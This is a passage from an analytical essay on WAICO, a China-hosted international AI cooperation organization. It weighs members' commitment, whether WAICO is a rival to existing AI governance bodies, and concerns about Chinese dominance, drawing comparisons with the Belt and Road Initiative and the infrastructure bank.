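Italy's and Panama's withdrawals from the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction projects abroad, show that a government's signature doesn't guarantee lasting support. Italy joined in 2019 and left in 2023, complaining that its trade had benefited little. Panama announced its departure in February 2025 under growing American pressure, days after a visit from the American secretary of state. Most participants have stayed.

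Paying dues would be a better sign of commitment to WAICO, particularly if members paid in years when they got few training places. So would sending AI specialists to working groups, because a ministry that has only a few gives up staff it needs, whereas an ambassador already in Beijing can sign an agreement in an afternoon.

The best evidence of legitimacy would be a government complying with a standard against its own interests. Suppose the Council adopted a standard for AI systems that approve loans, and Malaysia enforced it even though its officials had opposed it and one of its largest banks had to replace its software. Malaysia's conduct would meet Scholte's test for legitimacy. But if a Chinese company supplied the new software on cheap credit, self-interest would explain Malaysia's compliance equally well.

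### Is it a rival institution?

The political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane gave a general account of such bodies in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014). Governments that dislike an existing institution can try to reform it. If they fail, they may turn to another institution or create a new one. Morse and Keohane call the latter competitive regime creation. One of their examples is the International Renewable Energy Agency. Germany and its partners founded it in 2009 because they thought the International Energy Agency, whose members are OECD countries, favoured fossil fuels and nuclear power.

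Their account has three conditions: an institution with established rules already exists, a dissatisfied coalition turns to an alternative, and the alternative's rules conflict with the existing ones or change them significantly.

WAICO meets the first condition only loosely, because AI had no central institution comparable to the International Energy Agency when China proposed it. The testing network was eight months old, the summits had no permanent staff, and the UN panel did not yet exist. WAICO may therefore be more an early attempt to shape an international order for AI than a challenge to an established one.

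The second condition fits China well. China attended Bletchley but is not a member of the testing network. In October 2023 it published its own Global AI Governance Initiative, which stressed sovereignty and a central role for the UN. SESEC sees WAICO as the result of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative "rather than accepting existing rules". The other members make a less convincing coalition. Some are dissatisfied, but Brazil and Kenya have kept their places in the older bodies, and governments that wanted to replace those bodies would probably put less effort into them.

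The third condition has not been met so far. Training officials in Shanghai does not conflict with testing models in London, and one of WAICO's priorities is to support the UN. Guterres attended the signing and called the organization a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative. This could change if WAICO approved one method for testing AI agents and the testing network recommended another. Kenya would then have to choose between them or pay for both. Companies selling in many countries would face the same duplication, and some would probably lobby for whichever test was easier to pass.

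Rivalry can help smaller countries while it lasts. A Kenyan minister who can get training from China, for example, has a better chance of getting computing power from Britain or the United States. But rivalry also fragments AI governance. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, describes AI governance as already badly fragmented, yet another organization makes the problem worse unless others close or merge.

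### One host and one leading power

Critics can object that WAICO repeats the inequality it is supposed to correct. China proposed it and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai, and most other members have little AI technology of their own. SESEC asks whether WAICO's openness will lead to real pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese standards in practice. European standards bodies have an interest in raising this question because they compete with Chinese ones, but the question is fair. If one country supplies most of the engineers in a working group, the group may adopt that country's standard even if every member has a vote.

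The host also has influence that no voting rule removes. It decides who gets a visa, and its laws and censors affect what staff can read and publish. US visa restrictions, for example, helped drive the criminal court's annual meeting out of New York. An Indian or Taiwanese expert might have similar trouble reaching a meeting in Shanghai.

China replies that developing countries are seriously underrepresented elsewhere and that WAICO is open to all of them. Chinese officials describe its method as "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits". Guo said China had ratified first to show its sincerity, and promised that WAICO's work would focus on capacity building for the Global South.

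The membership of the testing network shows that the point about underrepresentation is largely correct. But the critics' concern is who makes decisions, which open membership does not address. Capacity building could address it better, because a country with its own engineers can argue over a draft standard or refuse a bad product. Much depends on what the courses teach. Learning to evaluate AI systems from any supplier would make a country more independent, while learning to operate one Chinese company's software would mostly make it more likely to keep buying from that company.

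The infrastructure bank suggests that an organization can attract members even when its founder dominates it. China holds more than a quarter of the bank's votes, enough to block major decisions, and both presidents have been Chinese. Yet the bank has more than 100 members, including Britain and Germany. Members gain contracts and influence over billions of dollars in loans, and the bank often works alongside the World Bank and follows similar lending rules.

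That confidence has limits. In 2023 Canada suspended its dealings with the bank after the bank's communications chief, a Canadian, resigned, alleging that Communist Party members controlled it from inside. The bank denied this, and its internal review found no evidence. A bank can point to its loans and audited accounts to defend its independence, but WAICO will find it harder to show independence if its main products are standards and training. Its choice of first leader will therefore attract attention. A Brazilian or South African could reassure doubtful governments, provided that person could hire staff and spend money without Beijing's approval.
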